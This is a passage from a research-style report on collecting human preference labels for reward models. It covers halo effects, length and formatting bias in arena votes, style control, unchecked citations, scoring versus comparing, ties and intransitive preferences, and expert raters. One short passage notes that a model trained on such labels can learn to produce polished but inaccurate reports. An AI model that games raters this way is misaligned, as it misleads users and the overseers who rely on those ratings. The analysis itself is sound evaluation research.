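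Crowdworkers also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in a response when it answered a different request, although neither kind of error depends on the request. An accurate recipe, for example, is still accurate when the user asked about something else. The instructions told crowdworkers to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that people form a quick opinion of the whole response and let it guide their answers to the separate questions, which psychologists call a halo effect.

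An overall score also depends partly on what earlier questions made the rater think about. For almost every error type, crowdworkers who had just completed the error list gave overall scores that followed the errors more closely than the scores of people who never saw the list.

Raters asked separately about the accuracy of reports A and B might therefore still be influenced by other qualities. A rater who likes B's summary box and table may also give it a higher mark for accuracy without opening any of its references.

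### Length and formatting in public comparisons

Much of the evidence on surface features comes from arenas, public websites where a visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of the 999 votes in which the answers differed in length. This is weak evidence that voters prefer length itself, because stronger models may write longer answers and win for other reasons.

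Analysts deal with this by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model, a method called style control:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f · Δ_f)

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, Δ_f is how much more of feature f answer A contains than answer B, in standard deviations, and γ_f is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The sum is over all measured features. If γ for bold text is positive, the formula attributes some of the wins of a model that uses a lot of bold text to the bolding and lowers the model's estimated strength.

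Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Answers with one standard deviation more bold text had 27% higher odds of winning when bold was the only feature considered. The figure fell to 19% when the analysis also included headers, lists, emoji and code blocks, and to about 11% when it added length and language. Longer answers tend to contain more lists and more bold, so the analysis can't determine how much each feature contributes on its own.

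An 11% rise in the odds raises a 50% chance of winning to 52.6%, which is hardly noticeable in one vote. But it changes rankings because it has the same direction across thousands of votes. With all the controls, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. In *RSI Arena*, style control narrowed the gap between the highest- and lowest-rated of its ten models from 365 rating points to 208.

The size of these effects depends on the setting. Zilinskas and colleagues found that bold text raised the odds by about 64% on questions about politics and 15% on education, although the estimates for smaller topics are imprecise. An additional standard deviation of length was associated with 45% higher odds among short answers and 6% higher odds among long ones. Hosking and colleagues similarly found that scores rose with length until repetition became a problem.

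In the full analysis, a varied vocabulary had a larger association than bold text did, at about 17%. Vocabulary variety isn't visible at a glance, so voters were responding to more than layout. The measure may partly capture specific technical terms, which a good answer often needs.

### Citations that nobody opens

Citations are meant to help readers check an answer, but readers can also trust a cited answer without checking it. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes on answers from models that search the web. A typical-sized increase in the number of citations went with roughly 23% higher odds of winning a vote (coefficient 0.209), and a typical-sized increase in length went with roughly 40% higher odds (0.334).

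For about 800 conversations, they also used a language model to label whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, while contradicting ones had no clear effect. Voters apparently gave an irrelevant page almost as much credit as one that supported the claim. The analysis is correlational and depends on the model's labels, but voters who opened the pages would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

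Specialists did better in SciArena, where researchers voted on answers to scientific questions. Zhao and colleagues report a coefficient of only 0.039 for the number of citations, compared with 0.155 for supporting citations and −0.154 for those that were irrelevant or contradicted the claim. The coefficient for length was 0.141, less than half of Search Arena's. Expertise may not explain all of the difference, because SciArena also converted every answer to plain text in a standard style, which removed much of what might have swayed voters.

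Even the direction of a citation effect can depend on the analysis. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes and found that one standard deviation more citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. Drawing on more varied sources raised it by 1.8 points. The two analyses may not conflict, because when the variety of sources is held constant, an extra citation is more likely to repeat a source the answer has already cited, which readers could reasonably find tiresome.

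In a second dataset, with only 169 comparisons, Hou and colleagues found that experts penalised answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list. This check is useful, but a reader can do it without opening a source. Report B would pass because all its references exist, including the study it describes incorrectly.

The SciArena team also reviewed a sample of votes from the wider research community. They set aside 17 votes because they didn't know the subject well enough, and classed 12 of the other 133 (9%) as wrong, meaning that most reviewers would probably disagree with the vote. The 9% is therefore closer to a measure of agreement than of accuracy.

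### Code, read and run

Code should be easier to judge because a computer can run it. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *BigCodeArena* that people need to see code run before they vote on it, and cite several older studies in which people often misjudged whether code was correct when they hadn't run it. In their example, two programs for a photo gallery website both look reasonable as code, but on screen one produces a working grid of images and the other falls short.

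The arena runs both programs and shows the results at the same time, so a faster model gains no advantage. Voters can click through the result and edit the code. The project collected 4,731 votes this way, but it didn't measure how much running the code helps human voters, because it didn't have people judge the same programs with and without running them. It made that comparison only with AI raters, and most of them matched the human votes better when they had the results.

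*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reanalysed the BigCodeArena votes and found that preferences between models were hard to separate even though raters could run the code. It attributes this to qualities besides whether the code works that affect the choice between programs, including readability, ease of maintenance and interface design.

Voters can also be swayed by how an interface looks, and many of the requests were for websites, games and diagrams. Running a program makes some faults easier to find, but others stay just as hard to detect. For example, a site that looks finished can still store its users' passwords unprotected, and clicking through it won't reveal that.

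Written answers about code have the same problem as reports. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attribute the preference to the answers' wordy, chatty style.

### Why raters judge by what is cheap to see

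Checking a long output takes far longer than reading it. Suppose a rater needs twenty minutes to read reports A and B, which together make 40 claims that the rater can't confirm from the text alone. If finding and reading the source takes three minutes per claim, checking them all adds two hours. In a seven-hour day, the rater could produce 21 labels by reading alone, or three by also checking the 40 claims. The assumed three minutes is too low for any claim whose source is behind a paywall.

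Few raters get nearly this much time. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for marking the errors in a pair of outputs, and the median crowdworker earned over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than 2.8 minutes. In that time they had to read a request and two outputs and answer up to twenty yes-or-no questions. The researchers also told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but at three minutes a claim they couldn't have checked even one. The crowdworkers who gave only overall scores spent less than 1.4 minutes per pair.

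Under these conditions, judging by appearance is a sensible use of time. If the more polished of two reports is also the more accurate in 80% of pairs, a rater who always picks the polished one gets about 17 of the day's 21 labels right, while a rater who checks everything gets three. The first rater scores much higher on the usual measures of a labelling project.

The four wrong labels all come from pairs in which the polished report is the less accurate one. These errors are systematic, so extra labels can't correct them. A model trained on such labels can also learn to produce more polished but inaccurate reports, and the shortcut may then be right less than 80% of the time.

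The effort of checking can't fully explain what raters overlook. Anyone who reads to the end can see repetition, yet in the tone experiment the crowdworkers marked it in 1.2% of assertive outputs and the researchers in 10.5%. The halo effect may account for this, since a reader who already thinks well of a text has less reason to look for faults. It would also lead raters to rely on their overall impression when they have to tick yes or no for a claim they haven't checked.

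Raters can also catch the worst errors without checking everything. Report B's central claim is wrong, and checking it takes three minutes on the same assumption. If a project told raters to check only the main claim of each report, judging a pair would take 26 minutes instead of 140. Raters would still miss errors in less prominent claims, but those usually do less harm.

### When a surface feature is a merit

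Surface features can make an answer more useful. A summary box saves a busy official time, and a table makes figures easier to compare. An answer may be longer because it is more complete. When the evidence is strong, a report that says so plainly is more useful than one that hedges every sentence. Users can reasonably want all of this, and a developer who trained a model to ignore it would make the model worse.

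Some of the arena data fit this view. In the French votes, code blocks helped answers to coding requests and slightly hurt answers to ordinary writing tasks, which would fit voters rewarding useful formatting. In Search Arena, the coefficient for length fell by more than half, to 0.156, when the user only wanted to look up a fact. Extra length also mattered most among short answers, which looks more like a preference for completeness than for length itself.

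Removing the influence of formatting from an arena's ranking may not make it a better guide to what models can do. Zilinskas and colleagues compared rankings with and without this control against seven benchmarks that don't use human votes. Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven, though each difference was small enough to be due to chance. On the broadest benchmark, the correlation fell from 0.717 to 0.703, and controlling for length and language as well lowered it to 0.635. The controls may have removed credit that good models had earned by organising their answers well.

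The benchmarks are evidence against treating an adjusted ranking as the corrected one, but they aren't conclusive, because they measure capability and a clear layout can be valuable regardless of capability. Style control lowers a model's score by the same amount whether its formatting helped readers or misled them. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side, which is sensible as long as nobody treats the difference between them as a measurement of bias.

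### Separating merit from bias

An experiment that varies presentation while keeping content fixed could separate the two, as Zilinskas and colleagues also conclude. The tone experiment didn't do this, since its instructions changed the claims in the models' outputs as well as the presentation.

An editor could write a plain and a polished version of each of the two reports, one accurate and one false. Someone would have to confirm that the rewriting changed no claims. Having raters compare the two accurate versions would show how much they value the presentation itself. If 80% choose the polished one, they have made no error, because both versions contain the same facts.

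Other raters each see one of the two false versions and say whether it contains a factual error. Layout doesn't affect whether the claim about hospital admissions is true, so raters should find the error equally often in both versions. If fewer find it in the polished version, presentation has impaired their judgment.

A third set of raters chooses between the original A and B. Half of them work as usual, and the other half are first told that the study behind B's central claim measured nitrogen dioxide. Suppose 70% of the uninformed raters choose B, compared with 15% of the informed raters. The developer may disagree with that 15%, but they weren't misled, because they knew about the error. The difference of 55 percentage points is the share of choices that depended on raters not knowing about the error.

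An editor can add or remove bold text, tables and summary boxes without changing a claim, so their effect on raters is easy to isolate. The effect of confidence is harder to isolate. "The zones cut admissions by a third" sounds more confident than "the zones may cut admissions slightly", but it also makes a different claim, and only one of the two fits the evidence. A rater who prefers the first for its confidence is also choosing its claim, so raters have to judge a report's tone against the strength of its evidence.

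## Asking for scores, pairs or rankings

People usually make fewer errors when they compare two things than when they score each one separately, but most of the evidence comes from items that people could take in within seconds. The advantage is less certain for long reports, and it may come more from seeing the outputs together than from choosing between them instead of scoring them.

| Format | What the rater has to keep in mind | What the reward model receives |
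|---|---|---|
| A score for one output | What each number means, held steady across the whole job | A number to predict |
| A choice between two | Both outputs | One win |
| A choice with strength | Both outputs, and what counts as "much" better | One win, with a weight if the developer keeps it |
| A choice with "tie" or "cannot judge" | Both outputs, and when to use the extra option | A win, an even split or nothing |
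| A full ranking of K outputs | All K outputs | K(K − 1)/2 wins |
| Best and worst of K outputs | The best and worst so far | 2K − 3 wins |

Training on scores needs a different loss from training on pairs. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) converted scores on a 1-to-7 scale to a 0-to-1 scale (a 5 becomes 0.67) and trained the reward model to predict the rescaled scores.

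The number of pairs in the last row is K − 1 wins for the best output plus K − 1 losses for the worst, minus the one pair counted twice. With six outputs, that gives nine of the 15 possible pairs but doesn't show how the middle four rank against each other.

### Why comparing may be easier

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that the apparent quality of an item varies from one look to the next, in a bell curve around a fixed value. A person comparing two items picks whichever seems better at that moment. In the simplest version of the theory, Case V, all items vary equally and

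P(A preferred to B) = Φ((w_A − w_B) / σ)

where w is an item's quality, σ is the noise in the comparison and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The Bradley–Terry model has the same form, with a logistic curve in place of the normal one.

Raters who give scores also have to use the scale consistently from one output to the next. Neil Stewart, Gordon Brown and Nick Chater argued in 2005 that people have no lasting internal scale even for the loudness of a tone, and judge each tone by how it differs from the one before. If the same holds for text, a report's score depends partly on what the rater read before it.

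Raters also use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), experts scored Chinese paintings from 1 to 5. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of scores at the two ends of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. Some of this variation comes from the paintings, since each panel saw a different set. But if a strict rater gives report A a 3 and a lenient one gives report B a 4, B may score higher only because of who rated it. When one rater compares both reports, the same strictness applies to each, so it doesn't favor either one.

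Choosing the better of two outputs doesn't show how much better it is. When the outputs are nearly equal in quality, a choice carries 2/π, or about 64%, as much information as a numerical estimate of the gap with the same noise. For such pairs, comparing the outputs is more informative than scoring both only if the noise variance of the comparison is less than 64% of the variance in the difference between the scores.

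### When comparing beats scoring

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Shah, Parekh and colleagues ran seven experiments with 100 crowdworkers each. They randomly assigned each person to give numbers or compare pairs, then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. The times are medians for the whole task.

| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
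|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Spelling mistakes in paragraphs | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of image search results (disagreement) | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of product taglines (disagreement) | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

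If people compared things by scoring each one in their heads, the two error columns should roughly match. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) also found a statistically significant difference between direct comparisons and comparisons derived from scores. Converting scores into comparisons is therefore no substitute for asking people to compare. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) explains that the conversion would be safe only if both kinds of answer had the same kind of random noise.

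The spelling task is the closest to judging a long output, because people had to search the text for faults. Comparing helped little there. People who compared had a 40% error rate, not far from the 50% that guessing would give. They also spent about a quarter as long on the text as the crowdworkers who counted the mistakes, so some of them probably skimmed.

The time savings may not carry over either. Most of these items took seconds to perceive, so giving the answer took up a large part of the time. Reports A and B take twenty minutes to read in either format, and picking the better one or entering two scores adds little to that.

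Shah and colleagues also compared the two formats when many judgments go into each estimate. Let n judgments cover d items evenly, with noise σ_c in a score and σ_o in a comparison. For large n, the worst-case squared error per item is dσ_c²/n for scores. For comparisons, it lies between 0.0008κ and 5/κ² times dσ_o²/n, where κ depends on how widely the items' qualities are spread and is at most ¼. Both errors shrink at the same rate as n grows, so comparisons have the smaller worst-case error if their noise is low enough. The theorem can't be used to work out how low in practice, because its upper bound for comparisons is at least 400,000 times its lower bound. They advise trying both formats on a few items with known answers. For reports, that means a pilot on pairs that already have gold labels.

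### Experts who judged the same items both ways

After their 15 specialists had each scored 50 paintings, Zhao and colleagues had each of them compare 612 pairs of those paintings on five qualities, such as brushwork and composition. The researchers turned each specialist's scores and comparisons into separate rankings and measured how far each ranking placed the paintings from the panel's consensus. The average error was 5.38 places with pairs and 6.64 with scores. The size of the error also varied less between specialists with pairs (a standard deviation of 0.99 places) than with scores (1.34).

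Much of this advantage could come from the extra work that went into the pairs. An expert compared each painting about 24 times on each quality but scored it only once, and the comparisons took 108 hours of expert time, while the scores took seven. A fairer test uses the scores to pick a winner or a tie for each of the same 612 pairs. In that test, kappa was 0.373 for the experts' direct choices and 0.306 for the choices derived from their scores. Even this test may favour the pairs, because every expert scored the paintings first and already knew them when the comparisons began.

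These results may not fully apply to reports. A person can look back and forth between two paintings, but someone finishing report B is comparing it with a memory of report A. The paintings also have no gold label, so the study measured agreement, not accuracy. The advantage of comparing pairs seems most likely to carry over to qualities such as layout and readability. Checking the claim about hospital admissions depends on whether the rater opens the study behind it, and neither format makes that more likely. Some evidence from text also supports comparison. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Song and colleagues on machine translation, in which people agreed more when they judged translations side by side than when they marked errors in one at a time.

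Comparisons rank items but don't show how good each one is, so Zhao and colleagues fixed the scale using a few paintings whose scores the experts agreed on. Two methods of calculating the final scores then gave results that differed by 0.157 points on average, compared with 0.282 without the fixed paintings. A project judging reports could do the same with a few carefully checked examples. If one of them were a false report with an agreed score of 1, a false report that beat another false report could still score near the bottom.

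### Scores and choices that contradict each other

Bansal and colleagues had people judge 500 pairs of short answers, all written by one model. Thirteen raters scored the answers, and thirteen others chose the better answer in a pair or called it a tie. After pooling three raters' judgments per item, they reported that the scores and choices gave different results for about 60% of pairs.

In most of those disagreements, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. This happened in 45.0% of pairs. The formats produced opposite winners in another 14.2% of pairs, about a third of the cases where both produced a winner.

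Some of this is ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues compared one rater's choices with the pooled choices of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting a tie against a winner as half. Counted the same way, the pooled scores and pooled choices agree on 63.1% of pairs, so changing the format made about as much difference as changing the rater. The format may still have an effect, because without one, two sets of pooled answers should agree somewhat more often than that. Unrelated answers with the same mix of ties and wins would agree 56% of the time, which suggests that many of these pairs were close.

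The format may have a real effect on people's judgments, since people can also choose one gamble over another yet put a higher price on the one they rejected. Bansal and colleagues suggest that raters weigh different qualities when scoring than when choosing, but their evidence is inconsistent. According to the abstract, people gave denser answers higher scores but preferred accuracy when choosing. In an example in the main text, however, those who chose favoured the dense answer and those who scored penalised it.

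The evaluation format also affected how well a trained system appeared to do. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI rater's scores and another on its choices, then used each to select the best of 64 answers to each of 553 new prompts. When people chose between the selected answers and those of an older OpenAI model, the reward model trained on choices improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points over unselected answers, and the one trained on scores by 5.3. When people gave scores instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively. The last two figures are indistinguishable, and the gap between the first two is only about two standard errors. But a project that evaluates a model in the same format it used for training may overstate its progress, and could check this by having some raters use the other format.

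### Scores given side by side

Raters can see several outputs together and still give each one a number, so whether to show outputs together is a separate decision from whether to ask for scores. *RankME* (2018) compared three methods on short sentences from three text-generating systems, with three crowdworkers rating each sentence. The first method used a six-point scale. The second gave a reference sentence a fixed value and had raters score each sentence relative to it, so that a sentence twice as good got twice the number. The third, called RankME, used the same scoring as the second but showed the competing sentences together.

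Reliability was measured by the intraclass correlation, which is high when scores vary more between items than between raters. For overall quality, it was 0.41 on the six-point scale, 0.60 with the reference sentence and 0.68 with the sentences side by side. More than two-thirds of the improvement came between the first two methods. The results also depended on asking about quality, naturalness and informativeness in separate tasks. When people judged all three at once, reliability for quality fell to 0.02 on the six-point scale, 0.22 with the reference sentence and 0.10 side by side, so the side-by-side method was no longer the most reliable.

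This is a good case for relative scores, but only for single sentences. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) used the method with five outputs at once. Hosking and colleagues used side-by-side scoring for longer model outputs but showed only two at a time, because they expected five to overload the raters. Even two reports of 2,500 words each may be a lot for a rater to compare.

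### The arithmetic of rankings

Rankings require less reading than separate pairwise comparisons. A rater who ranks six reports reads each one once and produces 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs, which takes an hour at ten minutes a report. Fifteen separate comparisons by different raters would need 30 readings, or five hours.

The 15 pairs from a ranking of six reports contain less information than 15 separate comparisons. Six reports can be ordered in 720 ways, so a ranking carries at most log₂ 720, or about 9.5 bits, compared with up to 15 bits for separate choices. A single mistake can also affect several pairs. If report B's polish misleads a rater into ranking it first when it belongs last, all five pairs that include B are wrong, which is a third of the total. In general, moving one output by m places in a ranking of K outputs corrupts m pairs, up to K − 1. If a different rater judged each pair,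 one person's misreading would corrupt only one pair.

Because these pairs are not independent, Bansal and colleagues kept all the pairs for a prompt in the same training batch, as was done for InstructGPT. The pairs also need to stay together when data is set aside for testing. If 14 pairs from a ranking are in the training set and the last is in the test set, the reward model has already been trained on most of the answer.

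### Preferences that go round in a circle

A rater may prefer A to B because it is more careful, B to C because it covers more, and C to A because it is easier to read. One score per output can't represent this intransitive cycle, because A's score would have to be above B's, B's above C's and C's above A's. If the evidence for all three preferences is equally strong, the Bradley–Terry model gives the outputs equal scores and predicts a 50% chance of either winning in each pair, even with more labels of the same kind.

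A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when each rater is consistent. If three raters rank the outputs A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Rastogi and colleagues set out several levels of consistency. Suppose raters choose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires them to choose A over C at least 50% of the time, moderate transitivity at least 60%, and strong transitivity at least 70%. Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's Case V are stricter still, since both fix the figure at about 78%. Raters' choices could therefore contain no cycles and still violate a reward model's assumptions.

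To count cycles, a project has to collect all three pairs among some sets of three outputs. If one output beats both of the others, there is no cycle, whatever happens in the remaining pair. If each wins once, there is. For K outputs with every pair judged and no ties, the number of cycles is

K(K − 1)(K − 2)/6 − Σ wᵢ(wᵢ − 1)/2

where wᵢ is the number of wins for output i. Six outputs with 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins contain 20 − 17 = 3 cycles among their 20 sets of three. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of the sets. Jahan and colleagues exclude sets as untestable when one output has already won both of its comparisons, so a published rate is hard to interpret without knowing which sets it includes.

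Random error also creates cycles. If a rater has a consistent order in mind but gets each pair wrong with probability e, independently of the others, a set of three will form a cycle with probability e(1 − e). An error rate of 17% would produce cycles in 14% of sets. Repeating the comparisons can help distinguish the two causes, because a cycle caused by random error will usually disappear, while one caused by competing qualities should return.

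Among the painting experts, between 0.10% and 4.47% of sets broke transitivity. But they judged one quality at a time, which leaves less room for competing reasons than judging which report is better overall. A full ranking cannot contain cycles, because the rater has to put the outputs in order, so its consistency is no evidence that the rater's preferences are consistent.

### Ties, forced choices and "cannot judge"

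A tie is evidence that two outputs are close in quality. Zhao and colleagues used a version of the Bradley–Terry model by Davidson, from 1970, that makes this explicit:

P(tie) = ν / (e^(g/2) + e^(−g/2) + ν)

Here g is the gap between the scores and ν reflects how readily raters call ties. If ν is 1, the chance of a tie is 33% when the scores are equal, 24% at a gap of 2 and 12% at a gap of 4.

Many projects lose the information that a rater judged two outputs equal. Bansal and colleagues dropped ties before fitting their reward model on choices, although the AI rater had called 47% of the pairs equal in their comparison of the two formats. A reward model trained this way isn't penalized for giving two equal outputs very different scores. Christiano and colleagues instead counted each tie as half a win for each output, which trains the model to give the two outputs similar scores.

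The drawback of allowing ties is that raters disagree about what counts as one. The painting experts called ties in anywhere from 0 to 25.7% of their comparisons, and those who called more ties agreed less with the consensus. A rater who calls a tie may also have a slight preference, which a forced choice would have recorded. If 60 of 100 such raters lean towards the better output, forcing them to choose gives a weak but useful signal.

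Forcing a choice does little harm if raters with no preference guess evenly, but it biases the data if they rely on the same cue. Suppose raters cannot tell which of two technical answers is correct, and 70% choose the more polished one. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices would score the polished answer higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, even though no rater had a view on which answer was correct.

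A "cannot judge" option can prevent this, provided it is separate from "tie", because a rater who can't follow either of two proofs has no basis for calling them equal. But raters will abstain most often on difficult prompts, so the reward model will get the least data about the outputs where it needs the most. Some raters will also abstain to save effort. The option won't prevent every uninformed choice either, since a rater who is taken in by report B sees no reason to abstain.

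For most complex outputs, a sensible compromise is to ask raters to choose even when the outputs are close, record how strong the preference is, and offer "cannot judge" as a separate option. Slight preferences repeat less often than strong ones, so the developer can give them less weight instead of discarding them.

### Matching the format to the task

No experiment has compared all these formats on long outputs, so the table is a starting point for a pilot.

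| Task | Format to try first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two long reports or programs | A choice with strength, plus "cannot judge" | Shows nothing about whether the winner is good enough |
| Ordering several short outputs | A full ranking, or best and worst if there are many | One misreading affects several pairs |
| Deciding whether an output is fit to use | A score, with checked examples for each level | Raters use the scale differently |
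| Measuring how far apart a few outputs are | Scores given side by side | Too much to keep in mind if the outputs are long |
| Ranking many systems | Choices with ties, spread over many raters | Errors that most raters share remain |
| Checking claims beyond the rater's knowledge | "Cannot judge", then a specialist | Slow and expensive |

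## Choosing, training and timing raters

No question format helps a rater who doesn't know that a fall in nitrogen dioxide is different from a fall in hospital admissions. A specialist in air pollution probably would know, but specialists are expensive and often disagree with each other on long reports. Better instructions are cheaper and raise agreement, although raters can agree more without being right more often. There is even less evidence on the effects of time and pay.

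### Experts on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Hwang and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests of expertise on long reports. They hired five experts through the freelancing site Upwork for about $31 an hour. Four had doctorates and one had a master's degree; four worked in computer science and one in mathematics. Ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes, so each ranking cost about $25, or roughly $8 for each of its three pairwise labels. Two experts ranked the reports for each of 200 random questions, so this part of the study took over 300 hours and cost about $10,000.

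Two smaller settings matched the questions to the experts. In one, each of the four computer scientists judged reports on five questions near their own field. In the other, each of the five experts wrote five questions on topics they knew intimately. Only one expert judged each report in these settings, so agreement between experts could not be measured. To compare settings, the researchers used an AI rater that scored the reports on relevance, coverage and two measures of citation quality.

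| Questions | Pairs of reports | Two experts agree | Expert and AI rater agree | Rank correlation with AI rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 600 | 55.0% | 51.6% | 0.25 |
| Near the expert's field | 60 | Not measured | 65.0% | 0.50 |
| Written by the expert | 75 | Not measured | 57.3% | 0.25 |

The experts agreed with the AI rater less on questions they had written than on questions near their field. Hwang and colleagues conclude that an AI rater can approximate a general researcher but not someone with deep knowledge of the topic. In a follow-up, experts reviewed 151 disagreements with the AI rater over whether a passage was relevant. They kept their own answer about 15% to 17% of the time for both kinds of question. Otherwise, experts judging questions near their field were more likely to switch to the AI rater's answer, while those judging their own questions were more likely to call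 the difference subjective.

The drop from 65.0% (39 of 60 pairs) to 57.3% (43 of 75) could easily be chance, because its standard error is about 8.4 percentage points, larger than the drop. The true uncertainty is greater still, because each ranking supplied three pairs, so the pairs are not independent. The settings also differed in their questions, experts and report-writing systems.

Expertise may also not explain why agreement was higher on questions near the expert's field than on random ones. In both smaller settings, experts rated each report on the AI rater's four measures before ranking it. This lengthened the task to 90 minutes and may have drawn their rankings towards those measures.

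Even if deep experts do disagree more with an AI rater, their labels could be better or worse. They may notice errors that the AI rater misses, or they may have strong personal views about how to present their own subject. Only a comparison with gold labels could distinguish these explanations.

As with the votes on research proposals, results for whole systems looked better than results for individual reports. On random questions, the AI rater's ordering of the six systems had a correlation of 0.40 with the experts' ordering, compared with 0.25 for individual comparisons. Without Elicit, the correlation between the orderings rose to 0.70. The experts ranked Elicit fifth and the AI rater ranked it second, possibly because the researchers had converted every report to a common format that didn't suit Elicit's reports.

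### Experts and non-experts on the same material

Experts seem to pay more attention than crowdworkers to whether an answer is true. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) compared how raters explained their choices between answers, using 50 written explanations from experts in seven fields and 50 from crowdworkers. The crowdworkers had judged answers by WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that searched the web. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and crowdworkers 20 times. Completeness was the deciding factor in 12 expert explanations and six crowdworker explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. Crowdworkers more often cited conciseness or specific detail, which anyone can judge without knowing the subject.

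The two groups judged different questions, and the experts wrote roughly three times as much, which gave them more room to mention any given quality. For both groups, the most common deciding factor was how easy the answer was to understand.

More recent studies have had both groups judge the same material. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated three chatbots' answers to medical questions of the kind patients ask. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between the chatbots, while the laypeople rated all three favourably. For ChatGPT, the answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete were the ones laypeople found harder to understand. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) also found that crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than trained experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy. Training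 a reward model on such lay ratings would do little to make it score accurate answers above pleasant ones.

The choice of raters can reverse the result when they judge literary writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared 28 readers who had graduate training in creative writing with 516 college-educated general readers. When the models worked from prompts alone, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing for its quality, while the general readers preferred the AI's. The trained readers also agreed with one another more about writing quality, with a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.08 among the general readers.

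*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) found that this difference between groups shrank from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7 after the models were fine-tuned on particular authors' books, and both groups then preferred the AI's writing. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés and awkward phrases that experts had used to recognise AI text. If so, some of the experts' earlier advantage came from spotting surface features that a better model no longer produces.

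Experts also respond to formatting. In *MedArena* (2026), clinicians voted on answers to medical questions. Bold text and lists predicted their choices even after the analysis controlled for other features of style, but length did not. A specialist in air pollution is more likely than a generalist to spot the error in report B, but may still be influenced by its summary box.

### Instructions that make raters agree

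Rewriting the instructions can raise agreement as much as changing the raters. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) collected judgments of long answers to questions about images. It recruited experts in mathematics and 30 college subjects, at $250 an hour, and revised their instructions over several pilots. The final version described what a major error of perception, reasoning or knowledge looks like, and told raters to count serious omissions as errors and ignore minor or debatable faults. In one pilot, raters had objected to answers over whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil, when the picture didn't show which.

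The share of correctness judgments on which all three raters agreed rose from 0.61 to 0.75. If each rater is right with probability a and errors are independent, all three agree with probability 1 − 3a(1 − a). Under those assumptions, individual accuracy rose from about 85% to 91%.

For comparisons between two answers, with ties allowed, the rate of "non-disagreement" rose from 63% to 75%. Yasunaga and colleagues don't define the term precisely. It may mean that no two of the three raters picked opposite winners, which would happen by chance about 56% of the time. It can't just mean that the raters didn't give three different answers, because that would happen by chance 78% of the time, more often than either reported rate.

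The pilots had no control group, so practice may account for some of the gain. The new instructions also narrowed the task. Raters who ignore small faults have fewer things to disagree about, which is an improvement only if users don't care about those faults.

The experts also found problems that a cheaper check against an answer key would have missed. In the knowledge and mathematics questions, they checked answers whose final result was already known to be correct, and the project discarded about 40% of these samples because the reasoning was flawed.

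Changing a familiar task can also lower agreement. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) gave six trained raters a new interface and asked them to rank as many of the best summaries as they liked instead of picking one. Average kappa fell from 0.59 to 0.46, though it rose to 0.52 over the last 100 items. All six raters praised the new highlighting tool, including one who never used it. The researchers suspect that raters feel pressure to please an employer, so a project should check how raters use a new tool as well as ask their opinion of it.

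Detailed rules can lead raters to agree on ratings that don't capture what the researchers meant to measure. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) retells a case in which researchers wrote strict rules for classifying violence on television. Their raters agreed well, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds, short tasks and clear instructions, but warn against trying to define vague concepts exhaustively.

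Telling raters to prefer the report with more references could produce perfect agreement on reports A and B, because they would all choose B. Telling them instead to check what the study behind each main claim had measured would probably raise agreement too, but they would choose A. Testing both instructions on a few pairs with gold labels would show which one leads raters to the better report.

### Training raters to fit the algorithm

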